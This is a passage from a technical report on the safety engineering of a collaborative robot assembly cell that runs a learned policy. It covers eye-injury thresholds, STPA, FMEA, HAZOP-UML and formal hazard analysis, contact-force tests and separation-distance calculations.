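| Dislocated lens | 19,200 J/m² | 23% |
| Bleeding in the front of the eye | 20,200 J/m² | 22% |
| Ruptured eyeball, earlier estimate | 23,800 J/m² | 19% |
| Retinal damage | 30,400 J/m² | 15% |
| Ruptured eyeball, human eyes | 35,500 J/m² | 12% |

If the flat face of the tip hits squarely and the arm withdraws at once, a rupture looks unlikely, and the most likely injury is a scratched cornea, which usually heals on its own. The levels are approximate, as the two rupture estimates show. Alphonse and Kemper recommend a later analysis of more than 250 impacts that used a more robust statistical method. A 50% risk is also far too high to design for. An integrator needs to know the energy at which perhaps one eye in 10,000 is lost, and a few hundred tests are too few to estimate it.

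The favourable result depends on the whole tip making contact. If the tool hits the eye at an angle and only 1 mm² of its edge touches, the normalised energy is 125,000 J/m², 3.5 times the level that carries a 50% risk of rupture. The curves describe blunt projectiles, so this comparison only indicates a possible danger. An edge can also cut or pierce the eye, and *Eye injuries*, a medical summary published by the British government, lists laceration, penetration and perforation separately from rupture.

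A sustained push looks worse, because at the face limit of 65 N the pressure under the flat tip is about 230 N/cm², twice the 110 N/cm² allowed on a cheek. If only 1 mm² of the edge makes contact, the pressure is 6,500 N/cm², or 59 times the limit. An arm that stops pushing only when the force reaches 65 N would therefore exceed the pressure limit for the face with this tool, even without considering the eye.

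The cell may not even stay below 65 N. For measurements, DGUV represents both the face and the hand by a spring with a stiffness *k* of 75 N/mm. If an arm of mass *m* hits this spring at speed *v* without braking, and nothing behind the spring gives way, the peak force is *v*√(*km*) = 0.25 × √(75,000 × 4), or about 137 N. That is more than double the clamping limit for a face but just below the 140 N limit for a hand, so an integrator who checked only hands could approve this cell if the tool were blunt enough for only force to matter. To bring the peak down to 65 N through speed alone, the arm would have to slow to about 120 mm/s. The integrator still has to measure the force on the finished cell, because a real arm brakes and a real head moves.

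### Why a driven arm differs from a projectile

Unlike a pellet, a robot can add energy after contact because its motors keep pushing. At 65 N, they add another 0.125 J for every 1.9 mm that the tip moves forward, doubling the energy in the table within 2 mm. The distance the tip travels depends on how quickly the arm detects the contact and stops. At 250 mm/s, each hundredth of a second of delay adds 2.5 mm.

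The projectiles in the pooled tests also flew at least eight times as fast as the screwdriver, at 2 to 122 m/s. Eyes seem to withstand fast loading better than slow loading. Alphonse and Kemper report that human eyes burst at an internal pressure of about 0.36 MPa under slow loading, but at 0.91 to 0.97 MPa under fast loading.

This also affects the one force threshold for eyes that an integrator might use. Kennedy, Inzana and colleagues (2007), in *Development and Validation of a Synthetic Eye and Orbit*, built an artificial eye with a force sensor and found that 107 N corresponds to a 50% risk of rupture from a 4.5 mm pellet. The 65 N face limit is lower, but if slow loading reduces the tolerable force in the same proportion as the pressure, 107 N becomes roughly 42 N, which is below the limit. Nobody has tested this rough extrapolation, but it shows how little margin there may be.

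In many of the projectile tests, researchers removed the eyes and set them in gelatin, so there was no blink or upward roll to protect them. A living worker may have that protection, and a free head can also move back. But a robot arm keeps pushing, loads the eye slowly and carries a tool with edges, so on balance the projectile data probably understate the danger from the arm. The data are useful for rejecting a design whose energy is too high, but a low result can't justify letting the tool reach an eye.

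### Safety glasses

Safety glasses are an obvious remedy, and BGIA recommended goggles as an example of special protection for the sense organs. A lens keeps the edge of the tool off the cornea and spreads the load over the nose and brow. If the frame rests on 2 cm² of skin, a 65 N push produces a pressure of about 33 N/cm², well below the limit for the face. A brief bump is most likely to scratch the cornea, so glasses could limit the harm from most such bumps to a fright and perhaps a bruise.

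Safety glasses are less convincing against a sustained push. Because the worker is bending down, the tool tip could come in under the frame or from the side. Unlike a pellet, which bounces off, a driven arm can also push the glasses out of the way. The published risk curves are for unprotected eyes, so an integrator can't use them to estimate how often a tip would get past the glasses. A better test would put the actual glasses on a dummy head with instrumented eyes and drive the actual tool at it from several directions. The dummy eyes that Alphonse and Kemper describe respond to total energy and not to contact area, so the tester would also have to check whether the tip got past the lens.

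Glasses also work only when the worker wears them, even for a two-second glance at a jammed plug. They are cheap and worth requiring at this cell, but only in addition to measures that keep the tool away from the face. They don't make contact with the eye region acceptable under DGUV's rule, and an integrator shouldn't use them to justify a higher speed or a sharper tool.

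## Hazard analysis of an assembly cell

The injury data are a good reason to keep the screwdriver away from workers' eyes, but they don't show how it might reach them. In a hazard analysis, a team looks for those routes on paper before anyone builds the cell. The team works through the robot's tasks in a fixed order, asks what could go wrong at each point, and writes down causes and remedies. A team can find both example failures this way, since neither requires a rare breakdown, but it can't learn how often they will happen. The analysis also depends on someone imagining a worker leaning over a paused arm, because no method reliably produces that idea.

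Standards give integrators little help in choosing a hazard analysis method. *Orienting safety assurance with outcomes of hazard analysis and risk assessment* (Chemweno, Pintelon and Decre, 2020) notes that ISO/TS 15066 bases its safeguards on hazard analysis, but designers often can't tell which steps to follow. *Taxonomy for Early Safety Analysis of Human-Robot Interaction* (Manjunath, Kranz and colleagues) reports that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related control electronics, prescribes no technique for identifying hazards, unlike its counterparts for cars and aircraft.

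### How STPA works

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) treats an accident as a control problem, in which a command is wrong for the situation or a necessary command is missing. Leveson explains in *STPA Handbook* that unsafe interactions can cause an accident even when no component has failed. Failure B is an accident of this kind.

Benjamin Lesage of the University of York applied STPA to a generic cobot cell in which an operator hands over a component for processing. His *Considering human/machine interactions* summarises the method and lessons. The full results, in a 2020 draft, list 7 hazards, 70 unsafe control actions and 179 causal factors.

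The analysis starts with *losses*, the outcomes the cell has to avoid. For cobots, these are injury to people, damage to equipment or assemblies, and long interruptions of work. Because damage to assemblies counts as a loss, the same analysis can cover both misassembly and injury.

The analysts then name the *hazards*, which in STPA are states of the whole system that could lead to a loss. This is a narrower meaning than "potential source of harm". York's hazards include too little distance between robot and person, an operator in a dangerous area, a component not held securely, and a stalled production line.

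The next step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of the commands and feedback that pass among the operator and the machines. York's version also covers training, because an untrained operator may not recognise the robot's cues.

For each command in the diagram, the analysts look for *unsafe control actions*. They ask when it would be dangerous to give the command, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or hold it too long. York's command "grab component" shows how this works:

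- If the arm doesn't grab a component that the operator is offering, the production line may stall.
- If the arm grabs it at high speed, the distance to the operator may become too small.
- If the arm grabs it before the operator lets go, the operator is in a dangerous area.

Finally, the analysts look for *causal factors*, which explain how each unsafe control action could happen. York's draft lists about 2.6 per unsafe control action.

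### Following two York chains

One of York's unsafe control actions is processing a component in the wrong position or orientation. The loss is a damaged assembly, or damaged equipment if the tool hits metal where the program assumes a gap. The component may be out of place because the arm let go of it during handover before anything else held it. According to Lesage, this can happen because the component is too heavy, slippery or the wrong shape, or because the cobot's configuration assumes a different type of component or includes no check that the component is secure. The problem may also start with an operator who hands over a damaged or unsuitable component because someone miscommunicated the job or nobody trained a new starter.

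York's matching constraint is that components must be secure during transport, processing and handover, which rules out the early release. But a clamp can hold a component securely the wrong way round, so the cell also needs an orientation check.

In the other chain, the cell runs its process while a person is in the area. *SASSI* (Lesage and Alexander, 2021) describes an industrial cell of this type, used for spot welding, and uses York's entries to guide simulation tests. Here the loss is an injury and the hazard is an operator in a dangerous area. Two of the causes are feedback problems. The cell may have no sensor that can detect the person, or the sensor may be faulty.

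The analyst also has to explain why the person is there. An operator may not recognise the safe areas or the robot's cues because nobody noticed that they needed training, so nobody provided it. Lesage's examples are a new starter, a new assignment and a missing training record. Fixing only the sensor leaves these training problems in place.

### Failures A and B

Drawing the example cell's control structure exposes most of the problem. The policy sends movements to the arm and receives camera images, forces and joint positions, but it gets no signal from the latch, which makes failure A possible. The worker can see that the arm isn't moving, but no signal shows whether a safety function is holding it still, which makes failure B possible.

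Two commands matter most, "report success" for failure A and "retry" for failure B. The table asks STPA's four questions about each.

| When is it unsafe? | "Report success" | "Retry" |
|---|---|---|
| Given | The latch is open | A face is near the tool |
| Withheld | The latch has closed, and the arm keeps pushing until the plug cracks | The plug stays half in, and the worker reaches in to finish the job by hand |
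| Mistimed | The plug is still springing back from the push | The arm has been still long enough to look stopped |
| Stopped too soon or held too long | Does not apply to a one-off signal | The arm gives up halfway and leaves the screwdriver at face height |

Failure A is the first entry under "report success". Failure B combines two entries under "retry", because the arm moves near a face after a misleading pause. The table also lists accidents that are in neither story, such as the worker's hand in the fixture.

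Lesage warns that the difference between the context of an unsafe control action and its cause is subtle. The context includes only the true state of the system, and anyone's belief about that state belongs with the causes. In failure A, the context is that the latch is open, and the cause is that the policy treats a rise in force as a sign that the plug has latched. In failure B, the context is that a face is near the tool, and one cause is that the worker believes the arm is stuck.

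The analysts should also examine the worker's action of leaning in, which is safe during a monitored standstill but unsafe during an ordinary pause. In STPA, they then examine what feedback the worker had, whereas an accident investigator might simply blame the worker. A lamp that lights only when a safety function is holding the arm is a better remedy than training the worker. If the diagram also includes a supervisor's instruction to check the latches, the analysts can see the link between the two failures before the first customer complaint.

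### Causes that a learned policy adds

The causes York lists include faulty sensors, unsuitable components and missing training. A learned policy adds at least four more that come from how people train and maintain it.

A reward for insertion depth or a success label based on position checks only the plug's final pose, so latched and unlatched plugs both pass. More training won't fix this, because the policy is already doing what counts as success. The analyst should ask who or what judged each training example a success, and whether that check could detect an open latch.

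The people who recorded the demonstrations presumably kept their heads out of the way, so no recording shows a face above the fixture. When a worker leans in, the camera image is therefore unfamiliar to the policy, and its output is hard to predict when a wrong movement is most dangerous. The integrator can record more demonstrations with a dummy head, but these are unlikely to cover every way a worker might lean in.

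*Changed lighting or parts.* A new lamp, low winter sun or a shinier plug from another supplier can change the camera image enough to alter the arm's movement. Most of these changes wouldn't affect a programmed arm without a camera. The worker may see no reason to report them, since the job looks the same.

An engineer who retrains the robot's policy to seat more plugs may see no reason to repeat the safety review, even though the arm may now pause for longer or swing higher on retries.

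Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML*, notes that IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at the three highest of its four reliability grades. This advice is another reason to have separate safety functions control whether the arm may move, even though a retry by a learned policy isn't itself a safety function.

### Constraints a tester can check

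The analysis should produce a constraint for each cause, and a constraint helps a tester only if every part of it is measurable. "The robot must behave safely near people" is too vague to measure. A much better constraint is "The tool tip must not rise above bench height while a person's head is within reach", since a tester can measure the height of the tip and the distance to the head.

The constraint still has a flaw in this cell. When the plug is half inserted, the screwdriver next to the gripper probably already hangs above the bench. A worker who leans in would break the constraint while the arm was standing still, and the arm could comply only by moving right beside the worker's face. Adding the word "exposed" to the constraint helps, because if the tip withdraws into a blunt sleeve whenever it isn't on a screw, the arm can comply before anyone leans in and then stay still.

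"Within reach" must also be defined as a distance. Suppose the arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop, the tool moves at 250 mm/s and the worker's head moves towards it at 1 m/s. The gap between them can shrink by up to 375 mm before the arm stops, so 400 mm is a reasonable starting value. Both this value and the thresholds in the table are provisional.

| Cause | Constraint | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The label checks only the final pose | The cell reports success only if the plug stays in place under a 10 N pull | Insert 50 plugs modified so that they can't latch. The cell must reject all of them |
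| No demonstration includes a leaning worker | The tool doesn't move while a head is within 400 mm | Place a dummy head at many points around the fixture and replace the policy's output with a full-speed upward swing |
| The screwdriver travels with the gripper | No exposed tool tip is above bench height while a head is within reach | Run retries from every plug angle and record when the tip leaves its sleeve |
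| A pause looks like a stop | After 0.5 seconds without movement, a safety function holds the arm until the worker presses a button | Jam a plug with a shim, wait ten minutes, and check the lamp and the arm |
| Lighting has changed | No insertion starts outside the tested range of brightness | Dim the lamp, add glare and cast a shadow on the plug |
| Parts have changed | No insertion starts with a part number or supplier that nobody has tested | Load a plug from another supplier |
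| Someone has retrained the policy | The cell runs only the version named in the current analysis | Load another version. The cell must refuse to start |

The button in the fourth row is similar to one that Manjunath and colleagues suggest, which workers press to signal that they have finished before the cobot acts. The button should be out of reach of anyone still leaning over the fixture.

The force of the pull test has to be chosen carefully, because friction might hold an unlatched plug against 10 N, while a much stronger pull could damage a good latch. The test also adds a new command, "pull back", which moves the tool away from the housing and possibly towards a person, so the team has to ask the four STPA questions about this command too. Lesage calls the process inherently iterative, and this repeated analysis is an example.

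### Failure modes and effects analysis

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts or steps of a process. For each one, the team lists the ways it can fail and the effect of each failure. Manjunath and colleagues describe it as common in the car and aircraft industries. Many teams also score each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, frequency, and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores.

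FMEA suits failure A well because seating the plug is a step, and "not latched" is an obvious way for it to fail. A team might score it 7 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 9 for detection, because the camera can't see the latch, which gives a product of 315. If the pull test lowers the detection score to 2, the product falls to 70. The team can make the same comparison with failure rates. If 5 of the 1,000 plugs a day fail to latch and the camera passes them all, the factory ships five defective units a day. A pull test that catches 99% would reduce that to about one every 20 days.

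FMEA is much weaker for failure B. No component fails, so a list of component failures would omit it. A list of process steps might include "arm pauses during insertion", but the team would probably write "lost time" as the effect and score it 2 × 6 × 1 = 12, near the bottom of the list. Even a team that thought of the eye injury could score it 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection, giving a product of 100, less than a third of the score for a loose plug. A team that uses FMEA for this cell should therefore address every irreversible injury, however low its score.

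Guiochet considers FMECA, a version of FMEA that adds a criticality rating, more useful in later stages of development because it focuses on reliability. That seems right for this cell. An integrator could use FMEA for the plug, the screws and the inspection camera once the design exists, and a different method for the shared space.

### HAZOP-UML

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, dates from the 1970s and is widely used in the process industries. Analysts combine each quantity in a plant with guide words like "more" or "reverse". For example, "temperature" combined with "more" means the temperature is too high, and the team then looks for causes and consequences.

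Robots have no obvious equivalent of temperature and flow, so Guiochet takes the elements to analyze from UML, a standard set of diagrams in software engineering. A *use case* describes a task and the conditions that must be true before, throughout and after it. A *sequence diagram* shows the messages and physical contacts between person and robot in order. A *state machine* shows the robot's modes and what makes it switch between them. The analyst applies each guide word to each element, so one use case with nine conditions and six guide words produces 54 possible deviations.

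The analyst quickly finds both example failures. The condition that must hold after the task "seat the plug" is that the plug is latched. One meaning of Guiochet's guide word "other than" is that the robot evaluates a condition as true when it is false, which is failure A. A condition that must hold throughout the task is that nobody's head is near the moving tool. The guide word "no" means that the robot doesn't evaluate the condition at all, which leads to failure B. The analyst can also reach failure B by applying "later" to the retry message, since a late retry comes after the worker has concluded that the arm is stuck.

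Guiochet reports on three projects. PHRIENDS and SAPHARI involved mobile robots with arms that work near people in factories, and MIRAS was a robotic walking aid for patients. A different analyst handled each project. The table gives the summed results for use cases and sequence diagrams.

| | PHRIENDS | MIRAS | SAPHARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations considered | 1,694 | 993 | 2,520 |
| Deviations the analyst could interpret | 768 | 297 | 152 |
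| Interpreted deviations that led to a recommendation | 394 | 157 | 86 |
| Hazards | 21 | 16 | 28 |

Each study took less than half a person-month, which is manageable for an integrator. In MIRAS, Guiochet also compared HAZOP-UML with a preliminary hazard analysis, a simpler method that a safety analyst and robotics experts had carried out in a workshop. HAZOP-UML found every hazard from the workshop and several more, including that the robot could get in the way of medical staff during an emergency.

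This is useful evidence that working through diagrams can reveal hazards that a discussion misses. But it covers only one robot, the laboratory that developed HAZOP-UML also trained the analyst, and nobody had an independent list of the true hazards. A longer list of hazards also isn't necessarily better. Guiochet doesn't test HAZOP-UML against STPA, but argues that STPA has no diagrams of scenarios and describes users as "controllers", which he finds unclear for interactions between people and robots. For failure B, treating the worker as a controller is helpful because it leads the analyst to ask what the worker could see.

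Guiochet also acknowledges that the diagrams and tables don't record conditions like light level. This is a serious gap for a learned policy that uses a camera. An integrator can partly fill it by adding the brightness, part number and policy version to the conditions that must be true before the task starts.

### Formal checking with SAFER-HRC

STPA and HAZOP-UML provide a structure for analysis, but people must still reason out the hazards themselves. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (2021) argues that this reliance on human reasoning limits how far such methods can be automated. In formal checking, a computer does part of the search.

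In *SAFER-HRC*, Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues developed such a method for cells that people and robots share. Engineers describe the cell, the task and the worker in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what is true at different times. A safety condition for the example cell could be ∀*t*: near(*t*) → ¬moving(*t*), meaning that the tool never moves while a person's head is near it. A program then searches the model for a sequence of events that breaks the condition. The method also includes formulas for human errors and an estimate of the risk.

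A model with only 18 combinations of states is enough for failure B. The plug can be free, half in or latched; the arm can be moving, pausing or held by a safety function; and the worker can be upright or leaning in. If the model allows the worker to lean in during a pause and the policy to end the pause at any time, the program will find the accident in which the plug jams, the arm pauses, the worker leans in and the arm moves. It will also find failure A, because nothing in the model prevents "success" while the latch is open.

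The result depends heavily on those two permissions. If the engineer assumes that workers lean in only when a safety function holds the arm, the program finds no accident and the cell looks safe. Askarpour (2020) makes the general point in *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* that formal analysis can help avoid dangerous outcomes only if its models, including those of human behaviour, are comprehensive and realistic.

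A learned policy with millions of parameters is far too large to include in a model like this. A practical alternative is to let the modelled policy command any movement at any time. The check then covers the safety functions around the policy, and a passing result stays valid after retraining as long as those functions and the modelled worker don't change. The check does not measure how often the policy would seat a plug badly.

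*Formal Verification of Safety Properties of Collaborative Robotic Applications including Variability* (2021) applies a related technique to a collaborative assembly task. The technique searches for places where the moving tool could clamp someone against a fixed object, and it accounts for modifications and adaptive behaviour. This search would be relevant if the worker's cheek were almost touching the housing.

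Safety engineers have been slow to accept formal methods. In *Co-Simulation of Human-Robot Collaboration*, Askarpour, Rossi and Tiryakiler (2020) therefore connected the checker to a 3D simulator, so that engineers can watch a dangerous sequence instead of reading it as logic. *Formal Verification-based Risk Assessment for Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* describes SAFER-HRC as an aid to human assessors, who still choose the measures that reduce each risk. This short paper compares a manual risk assessment with one that used SAFER-HRC, but leaves the details to a conference talk.

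### How far to trust the lists

A fair criticism of these methods is that their results depend on who does the analysis. In Guiochet's figures, the PHRIENDS analyst could interpret 45% of the deviations and the SAPHARI analyst only 6%, although both were studying mobile factory robots with arms. The robots and tasks differed, so the analysts may not account for the whole gap.

The gap matters less than it seems, because SAPHARI still ended up with more hazards than PHRIENDS. A serious hazard also tends to appear in many entries of an analysis. In MIRAS, the danger that a patient falls and the alarm comes late or not at all appeared 56 times across the three types of diagram, so an analyst could miss most of those entries and still find it. Guiochet also had a second trained person revise each analysis, and robotics and domain experts then checked the results. For the example cell, one of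 those experts should be a worker who has cleared jammed plugs, since that person is the most likely to mention leaning in.

Nobody can show that a hazard list is complete. Lesage says that STPA has no criterion for completeness, and Guiochet says that no single technique finds every hazard. A second method helps if it has a different starting point. FMEA, for example, starts from parts, while STPA starts from commands. Software can also reveal combinations that the team skipped. Neither approach helps if a command or a person is missing from the diagram. Real-world examples and practical guidance for STPA are still hard to find, according to *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot* (Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues, 2023), so a new team has few finished analyses to compare with its own.

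Long lists of causes are also hard to rank by risk. York's 179 causes come from a generic cell, and Lesage notes that such causes lack precision until someone defines the actual process. Ranking them would also require probabilities, which Guiochet says are usually too complex or impossible to obtain. A learned policy makes these probabilities even harder to estimate, because its error rates can change with each version. Severity is easier to judge, so an integrator can trace each cause to its loss and start with those that could lead to an irreversible injury and have no safeguard outside the policy.

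Lesage recommends recording these links from cause to loss so that the team can see which entries a change affects. After an engineer retrains the policy, the team has to reassess every entry that relies on the policy's behaviour. Entries that rely on a separate safety function don't need reassessment if the function still covers every movement the arm can make. For example, if a safety function holds the arm still whenever a head is near, the team doesn't have to reanalyse how the retrained policy moves the arm around a face.

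## Contact and stopping measurements on the finished cell

Once the cell is built, the integrator can measure how hard the arm hits and how quickly it stops. Neither measurement involves the latch, so neither can reveal failure A. For failure B, the example cell would fail a contact test before its first shift, because the exposed screwdriver presses too hard even on a hand. But no contact test can show that a blow to the eye is acceptable, and a short stopping time protects the worker only if something triggers the stop.

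### How a contact test works

ISO published a method for these tests, ISO/PAS 5672, in November 2023. BGIA had already described measuring principles in its 2011 recommendations, and Falco, Marvel and Norcross (2012), in *Collaborative Robotics*, had presented a prototype device that copies the stiffness of different body regions. Testers test the finished application rather than the bare arm. RIA (2018), the American robotics trade association, warns that nobody should consider a force-limited robot safe "out of the box".

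The tester takes the contact points from the risk assessment. ISO's final draft sorts contacts by whether the body part can recoil and how fast the force builds up. A body part counts as free to recoil only if the next fixed object is at least 500 mm away.

| Contact | Can the body part recoil? | Force over time | Possible case in the example cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Yes | Rises slowly, then levels off | The arm leans on the worker's shoulder |
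| Pinch | No | Rises slowly, then holds | The gripper slowly presses a finger onto the fixture |
| Impact | Yes | Rises and falls quickly | The arm's elbow knocks the worker's upper arm |
| Crush | No | Peaks quickly, then holds | The screwdriver drives a hand onto the housing |

A push usually needs no test because the person can easily get away. The other three types of contact should be tested unless the risk assessment gives a reason to skip them.

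The measuring device has a force sensor, a spring and a rubber pad, which together imitate a body part. DGUV gives a spring stiffness for each body region, such as 75 N/mm for a hand and 10 N/mm for the abdomen, which also needs a thicker, softer pad. If the layout keeps the head and neck out of reach, the 75 N/mm spring may be enough for the whole test, because it is the stiffest one specified for the remaining regions and changing springs affected the force readings only slightly.

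The tester fixes the device where the body part would be and lets the robot run into it. A pressure sensor records how the load is spread over the contact area. ISO calls for this measurement on whichever surface is sharper, the robot's or the obstacle's. If a hand lies on a sharp corner of the housing, the highest pressure may be on the palm, even though the tool hits the back of the hand.

DGUV recommends taking at least 1,000 readings a second and filtering out anything above 100 Hz. If the body part is trapped, the tester compares the lasting force with the clamping limit and any initial peak with the limit for brief contact. If the body part is free to move, the tester checks only the peak. The cell fails if either force or pressure exceeds its limit. The integrator then normally lowers the force and speed settings, and changes the design if the pressure is still too high. ISO requires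 the tester to repeat every step after a modification.

### The example cell on the test device

If a hand is lying on the housing when the screwdriver comes down at 250 mm/s without braking, the peak force is again about 137 N. This is below the 280 N limit for brief contact with a hand. But spread over the 0.28 cm² tip, it produces a pressure of about 485 N/cm², which exceeds the brief-contact limit of 380 N/cm² for the back of the hand.

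Slowing the tool to 195 mm/s would bring the peak pressure just under the limit, but the arm could then hold the trapped hand with no more than 54 N. A blunt sleeve with a contact area of 2 cm² is better because the same 137 N would produce only about 69 N/cm².

Lowering the force limit could also cause failure A. If the latch needs 60 N to close and the integrator limits the arm to 54 N, the arm can't latch any plug. The safety settings therefore have to be final before anyone tests how well the cell assembles.

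The forehead is harder to protect than the hand. The spring that represents it is twice as stiff, so the predicted peak force rises to 194 N, and the limit for the forehead is 130 N even for brief contact. Even a well-padded tool would have to slow to about 168 mm/s unless the padding absorbed enough of the energy.

Since there is no contact limit for the eye, a low force reading at eye height would not show that the cell is safe. The integrator has to show that the tool can't reach that height.

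### How much the readings vary

Repeated impacts can give very different readings. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports a force of 98 ± 44 N over 60 impacts of an arm against a measuring device at 400 mm/s. The paper attributes the spread to differences in aim, since the arm should hit the middle of the device along the axis of the spring, and in the timing of the stop command.

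The average is well below the 140 N clamping limit for a hand. But if the 44 N is a standard deviation and the readings follow a bell curve, about one impact in six would exceed the limit. A tester who stopped after three impacts would see no failures 57% of the time. The researchers had put foam on the device and estimate 117 ± 53 N without it, in which case about one impact in three would exceed the limit. A tester should therefore repeat each impact many times and judge the cell by the highest readings.

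Contact force also depends on where in the workspace it is measured. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) reports tests in which two cobots, a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa, moved downward onto a measuring device. The force varied by more than 100% within the workspace and was generally lower at points farther from the robot's base and at greater heights. If a tester puts the device at the far edge of the bench because there is more room, the measured force could be half of what a worker's hand would experience near the base.

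Calculations are no substitute for these measurements, partly because engineers can interpret the inputs differently. The formula in ISO/TS 15066 gives a maximum speed of *F*/√(*k*μ), where *F* is the force limit, *k* the stiffness of the body part and μ the combined effective mass of the robot and the body part:

1/μ = 1/*m*(robot) + 1/*m*(body part)

If the body part is trapped and can't move, μ is the robot's effective mass. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022) calculate speed limits for the UR10e in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*. The specification lets an engineer use half the arm's moving mass plus the payload as the effective mass, which is 15 kg for an unloaded UR10e. The maximum speed is then 0.26 m/s under the 280 N limit for the first half second and 0.13 m/s under the 140 N limit for longer clamping. Calculating the effective mass from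 the joint angles instead gives a different value for every posture and direction.

Svarny and colleagues measured 2,250 collisions with three robots. In some settings, an arm could move at up to four times the formula's speed and still comply with the force limits. The collision-force map study found the formula too cautious in some cases and not cautious enough in others, so an engineer can't assume that the speed it gives is safe. Svarny and colleagues also found that soft covers reduced the force of free impacts by about 40%. For trapped body parts, they couldn't separate the effect of the covers from that of the collaborative arms' own reaction to contact.

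Testers can either let the device move or fix it in place. ISO describes both methods, with a conversion for the fixed device. DGUV calls for a fixed device even for free contact, to make results reproducible. In the example cell, the formula gives 137 N for a trapped body part but 103 N for a 5.3 kg body part that is free to move, so a fixed device would overstate the force in free contact by a third without the conversion.

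Different laboratories may therefore disagree about the same cell. Scibilia, Valori and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Interlaboratory Safety Related Tests*, compared laboratories because integrators who wanted to test their own cells were still unsure of the exact procedure. *Proficiency Testing for Contact Force Evaluation in Collaborative Robot Systems* (2021) proposes three rounds of such comparisons to bring laboratories to a common level.

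The results of DGUV's *Analysis of force/pressure measuring instruments for uniform evaluation* have since led to changes in a test protocol from COVR, a project that publishes robot safety tests. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object* covers the peak pressure on a trapped body part, a test the exposed screwdriver would fail. But *Assessing Safety in Physical Human–Robot Interaction in Industrial Settings* (Samarathunga, Valori and colleagues, 2025), a review of 15 years of research, still calls for standardised validation protocols and points to limits in the current devices.

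### Testing how the arm stops

A stopping test measures how long the arm takes to stop, and how far it travels, after an event that should stop it. The tester runs the tool at the highest speed the safety settings allow, with the real gripper and screwdriver attached, and moves a test object into the sensor's view. One clock should record when the object arrives, when braking starts and when the arm is still. The time from the object's arrival to the start of braking is the reaction time, and the time from then to standstill is the stopping time. The tester repeats this in different postures, including with the arm stretched out, and keeps the worst result.

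A tester should trigger the same category of stop that the sensor will trigger in production, because Svarny and colleagues found that the category had important effects on collisions. They describe the standard categories as follows. A category 0 stop cuts the robot's power at once, every joint brakes as fast as it can, and the tool may leave its path. A category 1 stop brakes the arm under power and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop leaves the power on, and the safety system monitors that the arm doesn't move.

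The arm's safety settings can also change the result considerably. One preset on the UR10e allows a stopping time of 300 ms and a stopping distance of 0.3 m, while the least restrictive allows 1 s and 2 m. These values are upper limits, so the tester still has to measure the arm's actual stopping time and distance with this tool.

### The separation formula

The measured times determine how far away a person must be for the arm to stop before contact. ISO 10218-2:2025 has an annex on this distance, which ISO marks as normative, so it is a requirement of the standard and not just guidance. The usual formula, from ISO/TS 15066, adds six distances:

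*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *B* + *C* + *Z*ₕ + *Z*ᵣ

For the example cell, assume a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.3 seconds.

| Term | Meaning | Example cell |
|---|---|---|
| *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) | How far the person walks while the system reacts and the arm stops | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m |
| *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ | How far the tool moves before it starts to brake | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 m |
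| *B* | How far the tool moves while braking | 0.25 × 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.0375 m, if it brakes evenly |
| *C* | How far a person can reach into the area before the sensor detects them | Depends on the sensor |
| *Z*ₕ | Error in the person's measured position | Depends on the sensor |
| *Z*ᵣ | Error in the robot's position | Depends on the robot |

The first three terms come to about 0.70 m. If the sensor detects the worker's body but not an outstretched arm, a reach allowance of 0.85 m and position errors of 0.05 m would bring the total to 1.60 m.

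The person's movement accounts for 91% of the 0.70 m distance, so slowing the robot barely reduces it. Halving the tool speed reduces the distance by 3 cm, while cutting the stopping time by 0.1 seconds reduces it by 17 cm. A stopping time of 1 second increases the distance to 1.91 m.

The rule that the tool mustn't move while a head is within 400 mm also needs a larger distance. The 400 mm was provisional and left out the sensor's reaction time. Even if the head moves at only 1 m/s, the first three terms of the formula add up to 460 mm.

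A worker bending over the plug is well inside all of these distances. Speed and separation monitoring would therefore have stopped the arm before the worker leaned in, but it would also stop the arm whenever the worker stepped up to load a housing. The integrator would probably find that unacceptable and look for a narrower rule.

In failure B, a stationary arm starts moving again, which measuring the braking distance wouldn't reveal. The dummy-head test from the hazard analysis checks for this. ISO has separate clauses on unexpected start-up and unexpected restart.

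### Why a learned path needs different test points

If the integrator has planned the layout and the robot's paths well, DGUV allows the tester to measure only a few selected contacts. This is reasonable for a programmed arm, but an arm running a learned policy may hit a worker's face with the screwdriver at a point the tester didn't select, because the arm may never have gone there during the tests.

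DGUV also asks for new measurements after a program change, and retraining the policy very likely counts as one. An integrator who retrains it every month would have to repeat the contact tests each time.

A better approach is to test everything the safety functions allow the arm to do. DGUV already says the tester must ignore any limit that isn't a safety function. If the policy normally moves the tool at 100 mm/s but the monitored limit is 250 mm/s, the tester uses 250 mm/s, and the predicted force is 2.5 times as high. The tester should also choose the posture and direction with the largest effective mass, even if the policy has never used them.

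Enforcing a limit on where the arm can move makes this manageable. Suppose a safety function keeps the tool inside a 600 × 400 × 300 mm box. A grid with 100 mm spacing has 140 points, so testing each point in three directions with three repeats would require 1,260 impacts, a little over half as many as Svarny and colleagues measured. The tester could reduce the number by fitting a collision-force map to a sample and then measuring the points where the map predicts the highest forces. The published map covers only downward movements, so the tester would need new data for a sideways swing like the one in failure B.

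These results should remain valid after retraining if the tool, the safety settings and the monitored space stay the same. The integrator would still have to justify this in the risk assessment, because DGUV advises remeasuring. Wear, repairs, crashes and new parts can also change the forces, and DGUV recommends yearly inspections.

With worst-case testing, one bad posture may force the arm to run slowly everywhere. The integrator can exclude that posture with monitored joint limits, but can't rely on the policy to avoid it just because it usually does.

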